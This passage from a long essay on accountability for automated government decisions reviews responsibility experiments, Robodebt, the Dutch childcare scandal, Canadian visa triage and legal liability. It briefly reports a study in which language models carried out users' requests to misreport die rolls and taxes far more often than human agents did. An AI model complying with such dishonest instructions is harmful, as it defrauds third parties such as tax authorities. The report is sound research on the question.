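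Green therefore wants institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency adopted the system. Green's evidence predates today's AI models, but the 2023 European experiment supports the doubts about human oversight. Greater accuracy also does not make a model's remaining errors easier to spot.

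The best reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, argues that oversight can also serve fairness in the form of accountability and empathy. An officer who reads each file and speaks to the family may make more mistakes than a colleague who approves whatever a very accurate system recommends, but she can give her reasons, listen to an objection and change her mind.

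Experiments that count correct decisions cannot show whether a reviewer is answerable in this way. Researchers would have to test whether she can state the real reasons for a decision, whether the people affected can understand and dispute those reasons, and whether she reconsiders when one of them turns out to be false. A reviewer who did well on all three tests might still make more mistakes than the software.

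The reply does not justify the policies that Green criticises, since they present the reviewer as a protection against bad decisions. An agency that employs people to explain decisions cannot cite them as proof that the decisions are accurate. It also need not have the same person check and explain decisions at the same time. If tests showed that the officer's routine checks made matters worse, the agency could stop asking her to approve scores and have her hear families' objections before any payments stopped. The family could then explain the payslip to her in person.

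## Whom people hold responsible, and how responsible they feel

A benefits officer may have the time and information to check a score and still feel that the decision was not really hers. Schmitz and Bryson count on officials to take care because officials expect to answer for their work. That motive weakens if working with AI makes officials feel less responsible, or if other people blame the wrong person when something goes wrong. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on volunteers who had little at stake.

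### People who oversee a system

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. An alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the screen showed six actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. It removed only unsafe actions, so in the first nine flights, participants with one option always had a correct one. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

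People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Narrowing the list improved people's decisions only when it left one option, so the participants who performed best felt least responsible.

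Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave people a meaningful choice. They warn against pseudo-choices, which give an overseer something to press but no way to prevent the harm. However, the last flight suggests that a pseudo-choice might make people feel just as responsible. None of the six actions would have saved the drone, so the people with six options had no more power over that crash than the people with one, yet they felt more responsible for it. An agency could exploit this by adding a useless button to the officer's screen. She might then feel responsible for a decision she could not change, but it would be no fairer to blame her.

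Another explanation is that participants with several options had probably crashed some earlier drones by choosing badly, and remembered those crashes when they answered. It is also unclear whether people with one option shifted responsibility to the AI system. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI system did not differ between groups, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of the system's developer did not differ.

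Kares (2025), in *Understanding the AI responsibility gap*, studied the same loss of felt responsibility in work closer to an officer's. One study looked at how far software developers and graduate students offloaded responsibility and stopped thinking actively when they used a language model for work. Another used simulated medical diagnosis to look for causes of offloading, including trust in the system, disclaimers and human-like design. The last varied how trustworthy the system was and how much it automated, to test whether trust affects responsibility by changing people's sense of control and how carefully they process information. Kares concludes that offloading depends on people's sense of control, how they engage with the output and how much they trust the system, and is not merely a structural or legal problem.

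Officers at the benefits agency need to know how reliable the score is, but if it is very reliable, they will have good reason to trust it and may come to feel that the decision is the software's rather than theirs. Reading each file before seeing the score might help with this too, because they would already have their own judgement to defend.

### Telling a machine to cheat

People who feel less responsible do not necessarily behave worse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour directly with a game that psychologists often use to study lying. A participant rolls a die in private ten times and reports the number after each roll, earning that many cents. She can earn more by reporting higher numbers than she rolled.

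In an experiment with 597 people, some reported their own rolls and others had a machine report for them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll herself | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
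| Examples | Chose a set of training examples that was honest, sometimes dishonest, or always reported a six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicitly a person has to lie under each arrangement. Someone who writes rules has to state that a roll of one should be reported as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to cheat.

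That explanation fits the order of the results, but the experiments do not establish what participants felt. The researchers asked many questions about moral emotions but found no clear interpretation of the answers. The explanation also does not account for why honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to spell out the lie, a drop Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

Delegating to a person can have much the same effect as delegating to a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for human agents and AI systems. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. A fourth study used a tax-reporting task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, and the researchers took 35% of whatever they declared and gave it to the Red Cross.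 On average, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. How vaguely people could ask for dishonesty seems to have mattered more than whether they asked a human or a machine.

The agents themselves differed much more. When someone asked for full cheating, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each person's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well.

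A few cents are a weak temptation, and the die game had no obvious victim. An official who sets a dishonest target could harm thousands of people, but she also has a career to lose and may leave a record that investigators can find. Still, a benefits agency should take the danger seen in these experiments seriously. A minister who wanted to save money by refusing valid claims would have to order officers to do so, and some would object, as Zacka's independent-minded civil servants do. If she could instead tell the software to maximise savings, she would never have to give that order, and there might be no officer to refuse it. This is another reason to require something like the written agenda that Baum and colleagues propose, which makes the person in charge put her priorities into words.

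### How observers divide responsibility

Researchers usually use vignettes, which are short invented stories, to study how people judge others. They change one detail, such as whether a pilot is a human or a machine, and show each version to a different, randomly assigned group. If the groups answer differently, the detail probably caused the difference. This is good evidence of what influences people's judgements, but it cannot show that those judgements are correct.

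Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or narrowly avoided crashing. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility from −100 to 100.

When the car crashed, participants rated the driver an average of 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the active assistant. When the car avoided the crash, they rated the assistant 137 points higher if it was active, and held it about as responsible as the driver. The assistant therefore received much more credit for a success than blame for a failure. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference. Yet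 when the researchers asked what the assistant was, participants mostly described it as a tool.

A follow-up with 194 people used the same crash story but removed AI from the description of the warning device. Participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues infer that the mere involvement of AI leads people to divide responsibility between the driver and the machine.

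Their evidence is stronger about the machine than about the driver. The driver's average rating was 28 points lower when the AI assistant was active, but it was also 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active. Their main analysis did not find the 17-point drop statistically significant, but the follow-up was much smaller than the original study. Perhaps people excuse a driver slightly whenever a device is involved. That would be odd, because a warned driver knows more about the danger and so seems to have less excuse.

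Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany with the war crime scenario that Sparrow used to argue for a responsibility gap. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Depending on the version, the pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions."

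Participants thought the bombing was equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less responsible than the human pilot but still rated its responsibility above the middle of the scale on average. In Japan, its average rating was not clearly above or below the middle. Sparrow had written that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but these participants mostly did not.

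Participants in all three countries held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot than when he had sent Woods. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command when a machine is involved, but their results show the opposite for the general. People excused humans only in the sense that they held the general less responsible than they would have held the human pilot. The average responsibility rating for the general and his pilot was about the same in both versions.

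The story described the robot as able to make its own decisions, which may have encouraged participants to blame it. They might have answered differently about a system that "calculates which target to attack." Kneer and Christen tried to keep participants from confusing causation with moral responsibility by asking separately whether each party caused the deaths and whether each was morally responsible for them. They leave open whether participants really thought the robot had intentions or only found it convenient to talk as if it did.

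### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors and consider two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan, what it found and whether participants learned its error rates.

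In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it much more harshly when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI system. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

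Some of the penalty may be fair. A radiologist who hears that a system has found a bleed has a reason to look again, so missing it is harder to excuse. How much harder depends on how often the system has been right, as it does for the benefits officer and her fraud score. If half the system's alerts are false, a careful radiologist will reject many of them and occasionally reject a correct one.

Information about the AI's errors did change people's views. When the AI had also missed the bleeding and participants learned how often it wrongly cleared a scan, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That is a plausible explanation when the radiologist disagreed with the AI, but in this version they agreed. If participants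 thought the error rate was low, they may have reasoned that a bleed even a good system missed must have been hard to see.

The team used the same case in a 2026 follow-up, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The share of participants who held the radiologist liable fell from nearly three-quarters to 53% if the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. It is not known whether a second review would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses something (AJMC, 2026). Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Radiology Business that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because the disagreement will be used against them if they are wrong.

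A larger experiment found a similar pattern in cancer treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 members of the American public, 1,358 of the German public and 248 German physicians. They all read about a patient harmed by chemotherapy after her doctor had consulted an AI system. The system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

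The researchers grouped their results by whether the doctor followed the AI. Grouping the American averages by the dose that the patient actually received makes the influence of the advice easier to see:

| Dose the patient received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated the doctor's decision about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was, and about 0.3 points more reasonable when the doctor gave the standard dose. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose had neither advantage and received the lowest rating. Even this rating was above the middle of the scale, so the average participant still thought the decision fairly reasonable. German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts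 appoint, also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it.

In both experiments, participants knew that the patient had been harmed, and they judged alone from a short text. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But a doctor who believes that jurors think this way has a motive to follow the AI even when she disagrees with it. That would worsen automation bias, because agreeing with the system would be safer for her as well as easier. The findings also add to Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, because the person closest to the decision may face extra blame even when the system was right and she overruled it.

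An AI warning reduced the responsibility people assigned to Longin's driver, while a correct AI finding increased the responsibility they assigned to Bernstein's radiologist. The results may differ because the radiologist considered and rejected the AI's finding, whereas the driver was using the assistant as intended. The benefits officer could be in either position. If she approves a wrong score, people may place some of the blame on the software. If she overrides a correct one and pays a fraudster, they may blame her more than if the agency had never bought the software.

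### What these judgements are evidence of

Philosophers who disagree about responsibility gaps can each find support in the same results. Kneer and Christen point out that Matthias and Sparrow would worry that the general's high responsibility rating is unfair, while Himmelreich and Königs could welcome it.

Both sides have reason to worry that the blame given to the robot may be misplaced and may distract from the people who should answer for the deaths. Kneer and Christen, following Danaher, also warn that companies and commanders could encourage such blame on purpose. For example, a supplier might advertise its fraud software as an intelligent colleague, and the public might later blame the software.

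The results also fit Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish someone for a harm caused by a machine. But in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Steven Kraaijeveld examines how arguments about this desire for retribution shift between describing it and endorsing it. The desire may be widespread without being a good guide to what anyone deserves.

Faas and colleagues treat holding AI responsible as a mistake that designers should try to prevent. Their participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible, which suggests to them that people saw the system as a moral agent. They fear that an overseer who sees it this way might assume that its recommendations already take moral considerations into account. For example, a benefits officer might approve a recommendation because she supposes that the software has weighed what losing the money would mean for the children,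 when it has only estimated the chance of fraud. On this view, the right response to the evidence is to insist more firmly on human responsibility and to give overseers enough choice and information to make that responsibility fair.

The other starting point that Oimann and Tollon describe is the practice of holding one another responsible. The results look different from there, because people's willingness to give a machine a share of responsibility could be an early sign that the practice is changing.

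The experiments provide only weak evidence of such a change. Moving a slider to say that a car's assistant is responsible requires much less of a person than resenting it or expecting it to apologise, and Longin's participants still regarded the assistant as a tool. A single survey also cannot show that attitudes have shifted. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated an earlier American study, by Kevin Tobia and others, to see whether views of medical AI had changed, and they found the same pattern. But they collected their data in 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people had used AI agents.

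Even a real change in the practice could be for the worse, as Fischer and Ravizza's objection to Strawson implies and Kneer and Christen acknowledge. If people get used to harms that they can blame on nobody, they may stop blaming officials and companies that were careless. A more revealing experiment would be to ask families that had wrongly lost their benefits whose explanation they would accept, who should repay the money and who should have to resign. If many families were content with an explanation from the software and asked nothing of the people who had chosen it, that would be much stronger evidence of a change than ratings on a scale.

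## What happened when governments relied on automated decisions

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, using a calculation that could not show whether they owed anything. The programme, known as Robodebt, involved no machine learning, and its method was basic arithmetic that was easy to follow. Even so, the government took five years to act on its lawyers' first warning, and investigators did not establish until 2026 that two officials had deliberately misled others about the scheme.

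### How Robodebt worked

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its overview of the scheme appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with the totals their employers had given the tax office, and asked them to go online to explain any difference. If they did not, software spread the employer's total evenly across the employment period the employer had stated, often a whole year, and treated the result as real fortnightly income.

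Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six months. She truthfully declares that she has no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her wages come to A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If she answered the letter by confirming that she had earned A$13,000 that year, the department could use her answer to calculate the debt, and nobody had warned her that it would.

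Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details before claiming a debt. Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and recover A$1.1 billion. The savings depended on eliminating most of the officers' work. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

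In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that the department would average most people's incomes. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the department calculated and announced debts during that phase.

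### What officials knew

The Royal Commission's overview describes a series of occasions on which people in government learned that something was wrong:

| When | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law | Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change, but the proposal they prepared for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
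| December 2016 and January 2017 | Journalists and a national welfare council reported wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal | Officials supplied a new and favourable legal opinion, and later gave a false explanation of why it contradicted the old one |
| Before mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department reworked those people's debts, did not appeal, and went on averaging |
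| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that person's debt as zero and arranged to ask the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General also advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government announced in November that it would stop |

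Some of the officials behind Robodebt deliberately kept what they knew from people who could have acted, which created the split between knowledge and power that Thompson described. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal.

The Australian Public Service Commission said in a statement on its own inquiry that front-line staff and junior officers had properly raised concerns, but nobody had listened. Having an officer review every score achieves little if her managers ignore what she tells them. The Royal Commission recommended that managers consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback.

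### Who answered for Robodebt

In May 2020, the government announced that it would repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and it cancelled other debts worth A$1.751 billion. Further compensation took longer. In September 2026, the government was still preparing a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

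Finding out which officials were at fault took longer. The Royal Commission published its report in July 2023 but sealed the chapter that referred individuals for further investigation. In September 2024, the Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services.

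Campbell failed to ensure in 2017 that the department sought legal advice about the scheme, and she caused averaging to resume that August when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate. The inquiry did not substantiate an allegation that she had misled Cabinet. Leon told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain", and she failed to stop averaging promptly after the Solicitor-General's advice. Both had already left the public service, so nobody could discipline them. For five years, they must disclose the findings if asked when applying to work there again. Four officials were still serving, and the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* lists their penalties as reprimands, fines and demotions.

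The phrase "ought to have known" reflects a knowledge condition much like the one FitzPatrick and Hart would apply. Gordon de Brouwer, the commissioner, wrote that "Simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it", and criticised officials who used phrases such as "we need to discuss" in emails so that they could later deny knowing about a problem. On this view, senior officials are responsible for problems they deliberately avoided learning about.

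De Brouwer kept the other ten names private. He argued that people might lose their current jobs if they were named, for conduct that would not have justified dismissal, and that fear of publicity would make officials less willing to cooperate with later inquiries. He treated the two former heads differently because they had held so much power and the public needed to see that such people were accountable. This compromise is sensible, but it meant that people with wrongful debts could learn who had led the department and not who had done most of what the inquiry criticised.

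Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) initially declined to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to Ky Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, an inspector then found that the NACC's head had engaged in misconduct by not adequately withdrawing from the decisions despite his ties to one of the six. A new investigation began without him in April 2025. On 11 March 2026, the NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that it had cleared the other four. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials helping to prepare the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

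Scott Morrison, who approved the development of Robodebt as social services minister and later became prime minister, was one of the people cleared by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that the NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The finding settles whether he was corrupt, but he can still be asked to explain himself. On 20 February 2015, he had agreed that officials should work on the necessary change in the law. By 3 March, officials stated in their proposal that no change was necessary, and he could have asked them why.

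Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face trial. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that prosecutors could not use key admissions from its investigation in a criminal court, and that the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The public got an explanation of what the two officials had done, but no court has punished anyone for it. Sparrow, who wanted someone to put on trial, would probably find this unsatisfactory, whereas Kiener could say the explanation was what the victims were owed.

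### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Unlike Robodebt, this scandal involved a self-learning model, which the tax office used from 2013 to select childcare benefit applications for staff to check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

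The model could put a family under suspicion, but a strict reading of the law then caused much of the harm. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Staff also stopped parents' payments because the tax office suspected their childminding agency. If the model had chosen families at random, the repayment rule would still have ruined them, although the burden would have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch nationality.

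In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised officials, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law, and the judges who had upheld its harsh application. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. Most of the ministers had never dealt with a childcare file, so in resigning they accepted responsibility in the way that Schmitz and Bryson call a useful fiction. But the resignation did not establish which of them should have acted earlier. Rutte's party came first in an election two months later, and he stayed in office. The election let voters judge the government, though many of them no doubt had other issues in mind.

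### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department took a more cautious approach, automating some favourable decisions and leaving refusals to people. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines its system for visitor visas, which sorts applications by complexity and can decide that a routine applicant is eligible. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. If the system does not find an applicant eligible, an officer decides eligibility as well. Officers do not see the system's rules or its analysis of the application.

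Keeping the analysis from officers should make automation bias less likely, because they have no score to defer to. The system may still have some influence, since an officer who receives a file with eligibility undecided can guess that the system did not classify it as routine.

The department also published more than most agencies do. It completed a standard impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, and Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model. The system uses a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple, readable tests. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. However, only nine of the 65 questions asked for a long written answer, and according to the assessment, supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, were often not public. The assessment rated the system's effect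 on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

To find out how applicants understood the process, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. About 5% fell into the three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas. One person described a friend who needed a visa to change planes and would spend about four hours in Canada. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stop and was refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient. Others compared waiting times because the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would harm their later applications.

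None of this shows that the system made a mistake. Officers wrote the refusals, long waits can have many causes, and people with problems are more likely to post about them. The posts do show that applicants were guessing, since they asked one another how much money was enough and whether an American visa would speed things up. Das and colleagues conclude that the department had made the system understandable to auditors but not to the people it affected.

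These applicants are also outside the chain of delegation that Strøm describes. Unlike benefits claimants, visitors from abroad cannot vote against the minister. Relatives in Canada may be able to complain on an applicant's behalf, but they would need to know whether to complain about an officer's judgement or about the rule that put the file in a slower queue.

### Hidden choices

Robodebt did not create the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described. Its software did not learn, and officials could predict that it would produce false debts for people with irregular work. People chose to average incomes, to leave out the phone number and to tell Cabinet that the law did not need to change. The name "Robodebt" is a little misleading because it suggests that a machine made these choices.

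Automation still made one bad choice affect far more people, and it removed the employees most likely to notice the mistake. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm". Officers used to check about 20,000 files a year, but by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notifications a week. An officer who had to telephone the student with the summer wages would have learned within minutes that she owed nothing. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* adds that the commission called the automation "extremely rigid".

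Responsibility is harder to assign for the Dutch model, because nobody chose the exact weight it gave each indicator. But people decided to let it use nationality, and other people decided what would happen to parents after it selected them. In Canada, the main choices are the rules for sorting applications, which the department has disclosed only in outline, and the decision to keep officers in charge of refusals, which it has disclosed fully.

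In the Australian and Dutch cases, automation mostly hid people's choices and did not remove their responsibility. Both cases are evidence against the idea that a government can never find anyone to answer for an automated decision. They are much weaker evidence about careful agencies, because neither government was careful. The inquiries also had powers that a single family lacks. The Royal Commission received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, and even then the corruption findings came almost three years later.

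### What citizens want

Public support for automation may depend on how much people know about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. The researchers randomly varied whether AI helped officials do the work. Every AI version described benefits such as greater efficiency, and some added a paragraph about one of three problems: the government might become unable to manage without AI, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

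When participants read only about the benefits, their average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work. But their sense that people were losing control over government decisions also rose, by 0.36 points from an average of 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. It rose to about 5.4 when the description mentioned any of the three problems. Trust then fell below its level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

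Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". They fear that early gains will encourage governments to expand their use of AI until the public notices the costs. The experiment supports part of this account, since people can trust a government more and feel less in control at the same time. But it did not follow anyone over time, and participants read about the problems in a paragraph that stated them. No version described human officials who were impossible to challenge or understand. Participants might have disliked such officials just as much, and Robodebt's victims had to deal with them as well as with software.

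In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (*Big Data & Society*, 2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system had calculated their welfare subsidy and that staff would confirm the amount. The scenarios varied who would have to account for the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and to whom (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant rated three of the nine combinations for trust, fairness and acceptability.

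Participants gave the highest ratings when officials had to answer to citizens, and the lowest when the AI system had to answer for itself or experts did the questioning. The differences were small. For trust, the preference for officials over developers was about 0.15 standard deviations, and the preference for humans over AI was only 0.03. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may have distrusted experts because they associated them with the government, so people elsewhere might respond differently. The scenarios also didn't include a mistake, and people who have just lost their income may care much more about who has to explain why.

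The preference for questioning the officials who operate the system fits the view that a person should answer for its decisions. But because operators are the people the public can see, it could also encourage a moral crumple zone, in which they take the blame for failures they had little control over. In Australia, the people who warned that the scheme was going wrong were often operators, while the officials who misled Cabinet's advisers and the Ombudsman worked out of public view. If the public is content to question operators, it might never question those officials.

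### Failures that nobody finds

We know about Robodebt partly because its mistakes were easy to see. The department billed its victims, many of them at about the same time, and some still had the payslips to prove the bill wrong. Even so, the legal question stayed out of public view for years. The tribunal did not publish its rulings at this level, so one person's victory did not help the next. When the first challenge reached the Federal Court, the department reduced the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The court finally made a declaration in a second challenge.

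A person whose visa application waits an extra six months because of a badly chosen sorting rule may never suspect the rule. Unlike someone wrongly billed for a debt, she receives no notice to dispute and has no records like payslips to check the decision against. Errors in an applicant's favour are even less likely to come to light, since few people complain about a benefit or a visa they should not have received.

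Scandals are a poor guide to how often automated decisions go wrong, because they leave out undiscovered failures and systems that work well enough to need no inquiry. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia set up a body, or expand an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. If that body checked random samples of decisions, including those nobody had complained about, it could begin to measure how many mistakes go undiscovered.

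## How the law assigns responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

A court that hears a claim about a harmful decision has to rule for one side, even if nobody clearly deserves blame. It can do so because liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, does not always require the knowledge, control and choice that fair blame does. Lawmakers have several tools that each relax one of these conditions.

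| Tool | What it relaxes | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal duty | Actual knowledge: someone whose job is to check answers for mistakes she did not notice | The officer vouches for each file she signs |
| Negligence | The person's own knowledge and ability: the court asks what a careful person or organisation would have done | The agency pays if a careful agency would have found the fault in its data |
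| Strict liability | Fault: nobody needs to have been careless | The software company pays for a defective model even if it took every care |
| Right to human involvement | Control over the original decision: the person who answers need not have made it | An official who had no part in the decision hears the family's objection |

### Lawyers who sign

In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers said he had not known the program could make up cases. This ignorance of a particular fact, which Aristotle might have pardoned, did not excuse him, because American court rules require a lawyer to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing, and both lawyers stood by the cases even after the court had questioned whether they existed.

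The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of similar cases. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal technology company Vaquill reported that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The threat of sanctions has not stopped people from filing invented citations. The numbers would also rise if more people used AI or judges checked more often, so the increase does not show that lawyers have become more careless.

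People who use specialist legal research tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that legal research systems that look up documents before answering still produce false material at rates of 17% to 33%. As an example, it points to *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. It also describes a new court rule that requires people to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

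This duty is fair because a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and delete the citation if the case does not exist. The benefits officer has no comparable way to check whether a family is honest. If the agency made her sign for every score without giving her more time, it would impose the same duty on her without the means to fulfil it.

Lawmakers could also protect the company that made the software by invoking the duty of the professional who uses it. The RISE Act, a proposal in the US Senate, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published details such as their training data, evaluation methods and known failures. According to VentureBeat, doctors and lawyers who used the systems would remain liable to their clients. That division of liability makes sense when the developer has disclosed an error and a doctor can catch it. But the law would make the doctor a moral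 crumple zone if it held her responsible for an error she had no way to detect.

### Companies that answer for their chatbots

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about fares. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024).

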